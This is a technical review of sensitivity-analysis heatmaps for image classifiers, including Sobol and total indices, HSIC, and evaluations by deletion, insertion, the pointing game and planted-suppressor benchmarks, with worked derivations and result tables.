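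In the ordinary network's horse heatmap, the brightest pixels were at the bottom of the green channel, where there is often grass. In the replicated network's, Hahn could make out the outline of a horse. Hahn concludes that the ordinary network seems to rely on the ground instead of the animal, which would be a useful warning to a developer. But a measure of association cannot confirm this. Horses standing on grass may be more likely to appear whole and from the side, which would make them easier to recognise even for a network that ignored the grass. Computing τ′ from the horse images alone would test whether changing the ground changes the loss. Comparing two networks trained with the same optimiser would also help, since some of the difference between the heatmaps could come from the networks' random starting weights.

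The two kinds of heatmap also differ at the top of the photograph. The association measure gave high scores to the upper part of the image, especially in green and blue, and Hahn took this as a sign that the background matters. In the τ′ heatmap for LeNet-5, the pixels near the edge were among the darkest. We would expect this difference if part of the background is a uniform sky. Any one sky pixel indicates the colour of the whole sky and so has a strong association with the loss, but swapping that pixel alone leaves the rest of the sky unchanged and barely affects the output. A dark border in a τ′ heatmap is therefore not evidence that the network ignores the background.

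### Removing pixels in order of importance

In a further chapter, Hahn examined whether the pixels most strongly associated with the label are also the ones a network relies on. Hahn replaced pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell. A better ranking should make it fall faster. Hahn tested LeNet on two datasets of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes, shoes and bags). Each has ten classes, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.

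The comparison involved five rankings, none of them based on a total index:

- **Association with the label.** This is the Xi-method's ξ, computed from the true labels with the Kuiper distance, which is the largest rise in any class's probability plus the largest fall.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation.** This method explains a single image by starting from the network's output and passing it back through the layers. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole output has been divided among the pixels. Hahn averaged the results over all images to get one ranking.
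- **Principal components.** These are the combinations of pixels that vary most across the images. Hahn took the 50 pixels with the most influence on the first component, then 50 more from the second, and so on. This ignores the labels and the network.
- **Structured deletion.** This simply removes pixels in a spiral from the centre outwards.
- **Random order.**

Hahn also tried four other distances in place of Kuiper's. On MNIST, the five rankings correlated above 0.8 with each other on both measures of agreement, so the choice of distance made little difference. On Fashion-MNIST, the Savage correlations were lower but still above 0.6.

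"Removing" a pixel meant changing it to white, black, grey or a random shade, without retraining the network. The table shows the approximate fall in accuracy in percentage points. A dash means Hahn gives no figure for that combination.

| Images | New colour | Pixels changed | Relevance propagation | Association | Principal components | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | white | 100 | 30–40 | 30–40 | 65 | 30–40 |
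| MNIST | black | 50 | 10 | 10 | almost 0 | 20 |
| MNIST | grey | 100 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | white | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | black | 100 | 35 | 10 | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | grey | 100 | 25 | 5–8 | 5–8 | 5–8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | random | 100 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The replacement colour strongly affected the results. On MNIST, the principal-component ranking was by far the best when pixels became white and nearly useless when they became black, partly because changing a pixel to the colour it already has does nothing. Painting pixels or swapping them between images can also produce images unlike the training data, so the fall in accuracy partly measures how the network responds to unfamiliar images.

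On the digits, the spiral did about as well as relevance propagation and the association measure, although it uses no information about the network or the labels. The digits are centred, so any ranking that starts in the middle will do well. A centre-out ranking should therefore be a standard baseline for dataset heatmaps, including the CIFAR-10 ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the spiral was worse than random order when pixels became white, so there the test distinguishes rankings that reflect image content from those that merely favour the centre.

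Hahn finds no straightforward answer, but concludes that pixels with a strong statistical dependence on the label are also important to the trained network. The MNIST results fit this conclusion. On Fashion-MNIST, relevance propagation caused a much larger fall than the association measure for three of the four colours after 100 pixels. The association measure caught up only after about 120 pixels with random shades and 170 with grey. The pixels LeNet relied on most were therefore often not those most closely associated with the label.

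No ranking used τ′ or τ², so the chapter provides no evidence for or against total indices. Adding τ′ would have been easy, but it is not obvious that it would do best, because it measures the effect of changing one pixel while the others stay the same, and the test changes up to several hundred pixels together.

### Heatmaps from labels and from predictions

In their paper on the Xi-method, Borgonovo and colleagues also used Fashion-MNIST and a LeNet, which was 94 per cent accurate. They sorted pixel values into ten bins and made one heatmap of ξ from the true labels and another from the network's predicted classes. The two heatmaps looked almost the same, and their Spearman correlation was between 0.993 and 0.997, depending on the distance. They conclude that the network's predictions preserve the statistical dependence in the data.

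The similarity between the heatmaps for the predicted and true classes reveals little about how the network works. At 94 per cent accuracy, the predicted class is the true class for nearly every image, so the two heatmaps come from nearly the same data. Another network with the same accuracy would produce a similar heatmap even if it used different pixels.

Their heatmaps are more informative about the classes. The brightest pixels over all classes were in the area around the exact centre, not at the centre itself. Heatmaps for single classes show why a pixel can matter without lying on the object. The most important pixels for trousers were in the empty space between the legs, and those for T-shirts were where a long sleeve would have been. An empty area can identify a garment as well as the fabric does, and the association measure detects this without painting over any pixels.

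A total index could also highlight the space between the legs, but only if the network's output changed when a pixel there was replaced with one from another image. A trouser leg is several pixels wide, so a single bright pixel in the gap might not change the network's classification from trousers to dress. Replacing all the pixels in the gap together would be a fairer test.

### Later work

The CIFAR-10 study still seems to be the main example of τ′ heatmaps for photographs, with no obvious successor that uses newer networks or larger images. More recent progress has been on measures of association. *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* (Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis, 2025) defines a coefficient ψ for targets that are unordered classes. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 exactly when the class is independent of the feature and 1 exactly when the feature determines the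 class.

Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis were motivated by a limitation of Sourav Chatterjee's popular 2021 coefficient, which requires numerical targets. One can number the classes arbitrarily, but they prove that renumbering them can move the result from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The Xi-method's ξ also avoids this problem, but it is hard to estimate for groups of pixels. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example with 10,000 images and 25 bins per pixel. Dividing the images by the value of one pixel leaves 400 per bin, while dividing them by two pixels leaves only 16 for each combination of bins.

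ψ uses pairs of similar images instead of bins. It pairs each image with the one whose values in the chosen region are closest, then compares their class labels. If the region is informative, the labels will match more often than by chance. The region can contain any number of pixels, but very large regions may need many images before the nearest one is similar.

For a label with two classes, ψ equals the square of the label's first-order index. In the earlier example of two uniform features whose sum determines the label, each feature has a first-order index of 1/3, so ψ is 1/9 for each feature, and it is 1 for the two together. Like ξ, ψ misses pure interactions when computed for single pixels. In the earlier coin-flip example, ψ is 0 for each flip and 1 for the pair.

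## Heatmaps for single images, scored against gradient and perturbation methods

A dataset heatmap needs aligned photographs, and most are not aligned. Fel and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining one photograph at a time. They dim its regions by random amounts and treat those amounts, instead of the pixel values, as the features. They draw the amounts independently, as the original total index requires.

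### The Sobol attribution method

The target is the network's score for one class, before the softmax. The method has six steps:

1. Divide the image into an 11 by 11 grid. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 121 regions is about 20 pixels wide.
2. Draw two sets of 32 masks, A and B. A mask is a list of 121 numbers between 0 and 1, one per region.
3. For each region i, make a third set, Cᵢ, by copying A and replacing only region i's values with those from B.
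4. Apply every mask to the photograph. A pixel with value x in a region with mask value M becomes Mx + (1 − M)μ, where μ is a baseline such as black. The region stays as it is at M = 1 and turns black at M = 0.
5. Run the network on all the masked images and compute each region's total index.
6. Enlarge the grid of 121 indices smoothly to the size of the photograph.

Step 5 uses Jansen's estimator:

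T̂ᵢ = Σⱼ [f(Aⱼ) − f(Cᵢⱼ)]² / (2 × 32 × V̂)

Here f(Aⱼ) is the score for the photograph under the j-th mask in A, and V̂ is the variance of the 32 scores for A. V̂ is the same for every region, so it does not affect their ranking.

The method needs 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the network. The 32 runs for B are used only to estimate first-order indices, so estimating only the total indices would take 3,904 runs. Treating each colour value of each pixel as a feature would take about 4.8 million runs.

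The masks come from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the range of possible masks more evenly than random draws. With 32 pairs of random masks, the standard error would be about 21 per cent for a region whose mask affects the score linearly. The Sobol sequence should reduce this error.

The index squares the changes in the score, so a region that counts against the class can be as bright as one that supports it. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested a signed version, in which they hid each region on its own and multiplied its index by −1 if the score rose.

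### What a zero means when the features are masks

Because the masks are independent, a region's index is zero if and only if changing its mask never changes the score, whatever the other masks are, except for combinations with probability zero. The network's output is then functionally independent of the region's mask, but not necessarily of the pixels beneath it.

For a linear network, the score is a constant plus the sum of the terms Mᵢcᵢ, where Mᵢ is the mask value for region i and cᵢ is the change in the score when that region goes from the baseline to its real colours. A mask value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the index before normalising is cᵢ²/12. If the baseline and the region are both black, cᵢ is zero, and so is the index. The heatmap would therefore show a cat's pure black fur as unimportant even if the network used it to recognise the cat.

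Squaring causes a further problem for classifiers with two classes. If the target is a probability, the two probabilities are p and 1 − p, which always change by the same amount in opposite directions. Squaring removes the sign of the change, so a classifier of cats and dogs would have identical Sobol heatmaps for "cat" and "dog".

Drawing the masks independently also does not remove the effects of correlation between pixels. Masking turns a smooth surface into a patchwork of light and dark squares with hard edges, which no camera would produce. The patchworks are also far from the original photograph. The chance that all 121 independent mask values exceed 0.9 is 10⁻¹²¹, so the index describes how the network responds to photographs dimmed, on average, halfway to the baseline.

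In an experiment with film reviews, Fel and colleagues removed random words instead of dimming regions, then measured how fast a language model's score fell as they deleted the highest-ranked words. The signed index did better when the masks removed fewer words. It scored 0.598 (lower is better) with masks that removed half the words and 0.527 with masks that removed only 5 per cent, about the same as the 0.531 for hiding one word at a time.

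### The pointing game

In 2021, Fel and colleagues compared their heatmaps with others using two kinds of test. One is the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest pixel of a heatmap lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object, and the score is the percentage of hits. The table gives results for two photo collections, Pascal VOC and MS COCO, and two convolutional networks.

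| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Sobol | 87.7 | 89.6 | 54.6 | 57.3 |
| Sobol, signed | 89.8 | 86.7 | 55.2 | 57.5 |

The Sobol heatmaps scored better than RISE in all four columns and took about half as long to compute (6.4 seconds versus 13.2). They scored within about one percentage point of Grad-CAM, which needs access to the inside of the network but took only 0.015 seconds.

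The signed version did best in three columns and lost almost three points in the fourth. Fel and colleagues suggest that signs help because these photographs often contain several objects, and masking a different object may change the score most.

The pointing game rewards a heatmap for having its brightest point on the object, regardless of where the network gets its evidence. A correct heatmap would fail if the network recognised cars by the road. Correct explanations of many mistakes would also fail, though developers often most want to understand those mistakes. On VOC, always choosing the centre of the image scores 69.6, so much of the score reflects where photographers place their subjects.

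### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test requires no boxes. Like Hahn's test for whole datasets, it replaces pixels with a baseline colour in order of importance, but it takes the order from the individual photograph's heatmap. The result is the area under the curve of the class's score against the share of pixels replaced. A low area means the score fell quickly, so the heatmap gave high ranks to pixels that mattered to the network's prediction. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high area is better.

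Fel and colleagues ran both tests on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The first four results columns show deletion scores, and the last shows insertion scores.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 | Insertion, ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.233 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 | 0.154 |
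| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.122 | 0.524 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.264 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.546 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 | – |
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.370 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.258 |

The total index had the best deletion score on ResNet50V2, but only by 0.002 over integrated gradients, which had the best score on the other three networks. Among the methods that use only the network's outputs, the total index scored best on all four.

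Fel and colleagues take the gap between the total and first-order indices as evidence that interactions matter, but sampling error could explain part of it. The first-order estimator subtracts one large quantity from another, and with 32 ordinary random masks its standard error would be about a quarter of the output variance. With 121 regions, most first-order indices are far smaller than that. The total index has a smaller error when the index is small, so it ranks regions more reliably for the same amount of compute.

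The signed version did worse than the unsigned one on every network. It takes the sign of each region's index from how the network's output changes when only that region is hidden. If that small change has the wrong sign, a region with a large index drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

Occlusion did worse than random removal on all four networks. As in the earlier face example, hiding one region at a time may barely change the score, which makes the ranking almost arbitrary. Such a ranking can do worse than the random baseline because it removes complete squares of 20 by 20 pixels and leaves the rest intact, while the baseline removes single pixels scattered over the whole image and so damages every part of the object at once. On EfficientNet, Grad-CAM and the signed Sobol heatmap also did worse than random removal.

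An inverted ranking could also have contributed. The paper's main text describes an occlusion heatmap as the class's score with each region hidden, which is lowest for the most important regions. The appendix formula has the right sign, so it is unclear whether the ranking was inverted.

On insertion, RISE and Grad-CAM scored far better than the Sobol heatmaps. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) explain in *Making Sense of Dependence* that deletion favours sharp heatmaps, because the score falls fastest when the few most important regions are removed first. Insertion favours more diffuse heatmaps, such as those from RISE, because they also add useful secondary information from around the object.

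Fel and colleagues put the insertion results in an appendix, arguing that a good insertion score requires exploring images far from the original and close to the blank baseline. But their own masks also rarely produce images close to the original.

### How quickly the heatmaps settle

With 492 runs per photograph, the Sobol heatmaps scored 0.151 on deletion for ResNet50V2. The score improved to 0.123 with 1,968 runs and hardly changed after that, so half the default number of runs would have given almost the same score.

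Fel and colleagues also compared how quickly Sobol and RISE converge, using 7 by 7 grids, EfficientNet and 500 photographs. For each method, they made a reference heatmap with 10,000 runs and measured how well heatmaps made with fewer runs matched its ranking. The rank correlation after 1,000 runs was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000 runs, it was 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE.

Each Sobol comparison changes one region's mask value and keeps the others fixed, so much of the variation from the other regions cancels out. RISE averages over images in which all regions vary, so that variation stays in its estimate as noise.

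A high correlation here shows that a method produces a stable heatmap, but the heatmap could still be wrong. The low correlation for RISE also suggests that its reference heatmap had not converged, even with 10,000 runs.

### The baseline colour can decide the winner

As in Hahn's test, the results of deletion and insertion depend on what replaces the missing pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their baselines included black, the mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the baseline. Fel and Rémi Cadène, two of the researchers behind the Sobol heatmaps, co-wrote the paper.

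Picard and colleagues show that this happens even with a linear model, whose output is the sum of wᵢxᵢ plus a constant. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best deletion order is from the largest wᵢxᵢ to the smallest. Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all produce this order. If the test instead adds uniform noise to a pixel, the change in output depends only on the weight wᵢ and the noise, which favors methods based on the slope alone, such as saliency maps.

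The same calculation shows why an unsigned Sobol heatmap may not be optimal, even when its baseline matches the test's. The heatmap ranks pixels by the size of wᵢxᵢ and ignores the sign, so the test may remove a pixel that was lowering the score. The signed version gives the best order for a linear model, but it does poorly on real networks, which shows how far they are from linear.

Rankings by insertion were steadier across 11 baselines than rankings by deletion. However, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, as measured by the network's internal features. Insertion therefore mainly rewards methods that quickly produce images the network can recognise. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

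No baseline that Picard and colleagues tested both removed information well and kept the images natural. Networks confidently classified images containing only the baseline. They propose a separate baseline image for each network, designed to make the features in that network's second-to-last layer zero. This improves the trade-off but makes the test depend on the network.

### A faster measure based on dependence

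The Sobol method needs a separate set of masked images for every region. Novello and colleagues avoid most of the network runs this requires by using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). They divide the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, and each mask keeps or blackens every region with equal probability. For each region, they check whether the distribution of the network's scores changes when the region is hidden.

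Let Y₁ be the score for a random mask that keeps the region, and Y₀ the score for a random mask that hides it. With the kernel that Novello and colleagues use for the masks, the criterion reduces to

HSIC = ⅛ { E[l(Y₁, Y₁′)] + E[l(Y₀, Y₀′)] − 2E[l(Y₁, Y₀)] }

The similarity function l is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as the scores move apart. A prime marks a second, independent draw. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and HSIC is zero.

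The method uses the same masked images for all 49 regions, so its more accurate version takes 1,536 runs and 1.7 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for Sobol and 8.4 for RISE. The results for ResNet50 over 1,000 ImageNet photographs were as follows.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | µFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.187 |
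| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.182 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.230 |

µFidelity hides random sets of pixels and measures how well the fall in the score correlates with the set's total importance. Each of the three methods comes first on one test. The µFidelity scores have error bars of about 0.034, so Sobol's lead there is uncertain.

RISE beat Sobol on deletion, reversing the 2021 result. All eight Sobol scores for deletion and insertion match, to three decimals, those in the earlier paper, which used twice as many photographs. The scores were probably copied from it, so small differences between the methods may reflect different sets of images.

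Like the Xi-method's ξ, HSIC is zero exactly when its two variables are marginally independent. Here those are the score and the region's mask, so HSIC misses regions that affect the score only in combination with others. The next table shows three invented networks that output 1 or 0 based on two regions. Each mask hides each region with probability one half, and the values are the same for both regions. The RISE column shows the average score when the region is visible minus the average over all masks.

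| Output is 1 when | Occlusion | RISE | HSIC | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one region is visible | 0 | 0.25 | positive | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| both regions are visible | 1 | 0.25 | positive | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| exactly one region is visible | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the total index and occlusion detect the regions in the last row, though occlusion misses them in the first row. The total index is positive in every row, but it can't distinguish a network that needs at least one of the two regions from one that needs both.

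Novello and colleagues give a similar example in which the output is 1 only if the first of three inputs is low and exactly one of the other two is low. HSIC is zero for the second and third inputs, although all three inputs have a total index of 0.67.

Novello and colleagues find such combinations by computing HSIC for a pair of regions and subtracting the values for each region alone, which requires no further runs of the network. A total index can show that a region interacts with others, but not which ones. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. The researchers chose this photograph because it showed a clear interaction, and note that many photographs do not.

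### Shapley values of local variance

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) also measures variance around a single input, but divides it among the features using Shapley values. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every feature, then removes it from one feature at a time and records how much the output variance falls. As with Shapley effects, a feature's score is the average fall over all orders in which the noise can be removed.

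For a linear model, the VARSHAP score is the squared weight times the variance of the noise, which is the total index before normalising. With interactions, the score and the total index can differ even in sign. An example is g = x₂ exp(−x₁²) at the input (0, 0), with noise of variance 1. The output has variance 0.45. Removing the noise from x₁ raises the output variance to 1, because the output is most sensitive to x₂ when x₁ is 0. The VARSHAP contributions are −0.28 for x₁ and 0.72 for x₂. The total indices, which average over all values of the other feature, are 0.25 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

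Gajewski and colleagues want explanations that depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. In one experiment, they changed the data for a distant group of patients without changing the model's behaviour around one patient. That patient's SHAP values changed, while the VARSHAP scores stayed almost the same. A dataset-level τ′ could also change, because it averages over all the data.

The only images used to test VARSHAP were handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels, so it is unclear how well the method would work on photographs. Across the digits and two tabular datasets, the best VARSHAP versions had an average rank of 3.39 among eight competitors. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, averaged 3.74, and the LIME versions between 5.5 and 5.8. These averages include measures of stability and simplicity as well as accuracy.

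The replacement value again had a large effect. One test measures the correlation between the importance of random sets of features and the change in the output when those features are replaced. KernelSHAP came first in one version of this test, but in a version that replaced features with black, it came last and LIME came first. Gajewski and colleagues leave better treatment of correlated features to future work.

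### Single pixels in a vision transformer

*SensX* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2026) adapts the method of Morris, another technique from sensitivity analysis. Starting from a random input, a Morris walk changes one feature at a time and records the change in the output after each step. The usual score for a feature is the average size of the changes it produces. Like the total index, this score compares the outputs for inputs that differ in one feature, but it is not a share of the output variance.

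On a synthetic test in which the relevant features vary from input to input, SensX identified the top two with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for the best version of KernelSHAP or integrated gradients. This is stronger evidence than a deletion score because the relevant features are known, although the data are artificial.

Aggarwal and colleagues also applied SensX to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small square patches before processing it. The model had more than 150,000 input features, one for each colour value of each pixel. The SensX heatmaps were spatially coherent and revealed a systematic bias within the patches. An 11 by 11 Sobol heatmap could not show this bias because its regions are usually larger than a patch. KernelSHAP was infeasible with this many features, and integrated gradients highlighted features irrelevant to the task.

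### Recent benchmarks

In *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) compared Sobol heatmaps with LIME, SHAP and RISE. They tested whether small changes to only the highest-ranked segments of a face could change the detector's decision. When they altered only the top segment, LIME came first and Sobol second for all four types of fake. The test segments the face with the same algorithm that LIME uses for its patches, which may have helped LIME.

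Ordinary masks are a particular problem for such detectors, because a blurred or blackened region can itself look like a manipulation. Tsigos and colleagues instead filled the masked regions with pixels from an almost identical version of the face that the detector classifies as real. This improved the Sobol results for three types of fake and slightly worsened them for the fourth. This result is the most direct evidence here that unnatural masked images can harm a Sobol heatmap.

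The choice of metric can matter more than the choice of mask. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested 15 gradient-based methods with nine metrics on three datasets and two networks. The last column of the table shows one of these metrics, the similarity between an image's heatmaps for two different classes. A value near 1 means the heatmap barely depends on the class it is supposed to explain.

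| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution* | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation* | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.98 |
| Guided Grad-CAM* | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.909 | 0.86 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.670 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.61 |
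| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.40 |

*ResNet-50 only.

Guided Grad-CAM had the best pointing score, but its importance scores had about zero correlation with changes in the network's output. Both guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation mostly trace the outlines of objects, which is enough to get the top score in the pointing game. Deconvolution had a better deletion score than ordinary integrated gradients, even though its heatmaps were nearly the same for every class. The absolute gradient (a saliency map) came last on deletion but sixth of 16 entries on insertion.

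The last two rows differ only in the baseline. Averaging integrated gradients over 16 random-noise baselines, instead of using a black one, cut the deletion score by about two thirds. With a black baseline, black pixels receive no attribution, and Sobol heatmaps have the same weakness. Averaging over several baselines might therefore improve Sobol heatmaps too, but this study tested no perturbation methods, so it doesn't show whether that would work or how a Sobol heatmap would rank.

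No method wins consistently in other recent comparisons either. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), a method that learns the order of importance was clearly best on deletion, while a method called TIS was slightly ahead on insertion, 0.609 against 0.608. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation had the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. Some other methods did well on deletion but located objects poorly.

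*Less is More* (2025) tests the HSIC method, among others, on models that connect images with text. For one photograph of a chameleon, the HSIC heatmap failed to highlight the animal because of a watermark, and it scored poorly on faithfulness.

None of these scores measures whether a heatmap helps anyone. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that attribution methods did little to help real users understand a model. The methods were sufficient for finding biases in simple cases but ineffective in complex ones. Fel considers two possible reasons. The networks may rely on features that people do not use, or the heatmaps may reveal too little because they show only where in the image the evidence is.

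## Images with planted ground truth: do heatmaps mark pixels unrelated to the label?

Deletion scores and the pointing game can't show whether a heatmap is correct, because nobody knows which pixels of a photograph a correct heatmap should mark. Some researchers have therefore built artificial images in which they know which pixels contain information about the label. They put a pattern that depends on the label into some of the pixels and add a background that is unrelated to the label. If neighbouring background pixels are correlated, the pixels around the pattern can be used to predict part of the noise inside it, which makes them suppressors. The researchers then train a classifier and measure how much importance each heatmap gives to pixels unrelated to the label.

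Most of these tests come from Stefan Haufe's group in Berlin. A bright pixel counts as an error if it lacks the statistical association with the label that the group requires.

### A linear test with 8 by 8 pixels

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, made each image by adding three parts:

x = λ₁ a y + λ₂ d ρ + λ₃ η

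The label y is +1 or −1, and a is a fixed pattern with one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The second part is a distractor pattern d with blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength ρ varies at random from image to image. The third part, η, is correlated noise over the whole image. The right half of the image is unrelated to the label, but the upper right blob shows how strong the distractor is, so a classifier can use it to correct for the distractor in the upper left.

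The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. With the strongest signal, λ₁ = 0.08, the classifiers were almost always right. One measure of heatmap quality was the chance that a pixel from the label pattern ranks above a pixel from outside it, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Another was the precision of the highest-ranked pixels, which doesn't penalise a heatmap for leaving out part of the pattern.

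LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6 on the first measure. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation assigned much more importance to the upper right blob, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left blob, which contains only the signal.

Four methods came close to a perfect score. The simplest is the linear activation pattern, the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's output. FIRM, the "feature importance ranking measure", is closely related. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the idea to neural networks. These methods measure association with the output, and the test defines a correct pixel by its association with the label, so their high scores are unsurprising. For PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the heatmap for a single image closely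 matched the method's average heatmap over all images and barely resembled the image it was meant to explain.

### Which methods give a suppressor exactly zero

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduced the problem to two features and derived formulas for the scores:

X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂

The label Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. H₁ and H₂ are Gaussian noise with variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation c. X₂ is unrelated to the label, but the best classifier subtracts a multiple of it from X₁. Up to a constant factor, its score is

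g = X₁ − bX₂, with b = c s₁/s₂

The methods that Haufe and colleagues criticise, from gradients to SHAP, all give the suppressor X₂ a non-zero score when c isn't zero. "Pixel flipping", the basis of deletion tests, does too; here it means setting the feature's weight to zero and recording the rise in error. The nearest image that would change the decision also differs from the original in both features. SHAP's observational version still gives X₂ a non-zero score, and makes that score depend on the value of X₁.

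The linear activation pattern and FIRM give X₂ exactly zero. An M-plot, which shows the average output for each value of a feature, is flat for X₂. Shapley values based on explained variance are also zero for X₂ if one computes them from the single trained classifier, but not if one trains a separate classifier for each subset of features.

FIRM is the standard deviation of the average output given the feature, so its square divided by the output variance is the first-order index. The first-order index of this suppressor is therefore exactly zero, as the Berlin group would want.

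### Derivation: the total indices in the two-feature model

None of the Berlin group's tests includes a heatmap of total indices. The closest method tested is permutation importance. But the two-feature model is simple enough that we can derive both indices, with the classifier's score g as the target.

The score equals Z + (H₁ − bH₂). The value of b makes the part in brackets independent of H₂, with variance s₁²(1 − c²). The output variance is therefore

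σ² = 1 + s₁²(1 − c²)

For the marginal index of X₂, the swapped value has variance s₂² and enters with weight b, so

τ′ = b²s₂² = c²s₁²

For the conditional index, X₁ is fixed. If the label were also known, X₂ would have a leftover variance of s₂²(1 − c²). Since it isn't known, uncertainty about the label adds c²s₂²V/s₁², where V is the average variance of the label given X₁ alone. Multiplying the sum by b² gives

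τ² = c²s₁²(1 − c²) + c⁴V

For X₁, τ² = σ² and τ′ = 1 + s₁². The next table uses s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, one of the settings in the 2023 analysis, for which V is about 0.38. The indices are normalised.

| Noise correlation c | Size of X₂'s weight relative to X₁'s | τ² of X₁ | τ² of X₂ | τ′ of X₁ | τ′ of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
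| 0.8 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.80 | 0.80 |

Both indices are positive for the suppressor unless the noise is uncorrelated. Using a class probability as the target would change the values but not this result, because the probability always rises with the score. Wilming and colleagues' formulas agree with the derivation. In the same units, pixel flipping assigns τ′ to X₂ and permutation importance assigns it 2τ′.

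In this model, the total indices always correctly rank X₁ above X₂, and the normalised τ′ of X₁ is higher by exactly 1. The gradient can reverse the order because the weight of X₂ depends on its units, whereas s₂ cancels out of both total indices. In one of Wilming and colleagues' examples, the suppressor's weight is about twice that of the informative feature.

A correct ranking doesn't guarantee a clear heatmap. With s₁² = 9 and c = 1, the two pixels have τ′ values of 10 and 9, so they would look almost equally bright. At c = 1, τ² for the suppressor is V, the uncertainty about the label that X₂ removes once X₁ is known.

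### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear problems. Their grey images have 64 by 64 pixels and contain a T or an L made of four square blocks. There are four problems:

- **Linear.** The image has either a T in the upper left or an L in the lower right, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative.** The shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
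- **Rigid.** The T or L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR.** Both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing correlates the background pixels, which creates suppressors. Each of the 12 datasets has 40,000 images. The researchers trained a linear classifier for the linear problem, and a fully connected and a convolutional network for all four problems. They compared 16 explanation methods with four baselines that don't use the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

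One measure was the share of total importance that falls on the shape. Another was the earth mover's distance, the amount of work needed to move the heatmap's importance onto the shape.

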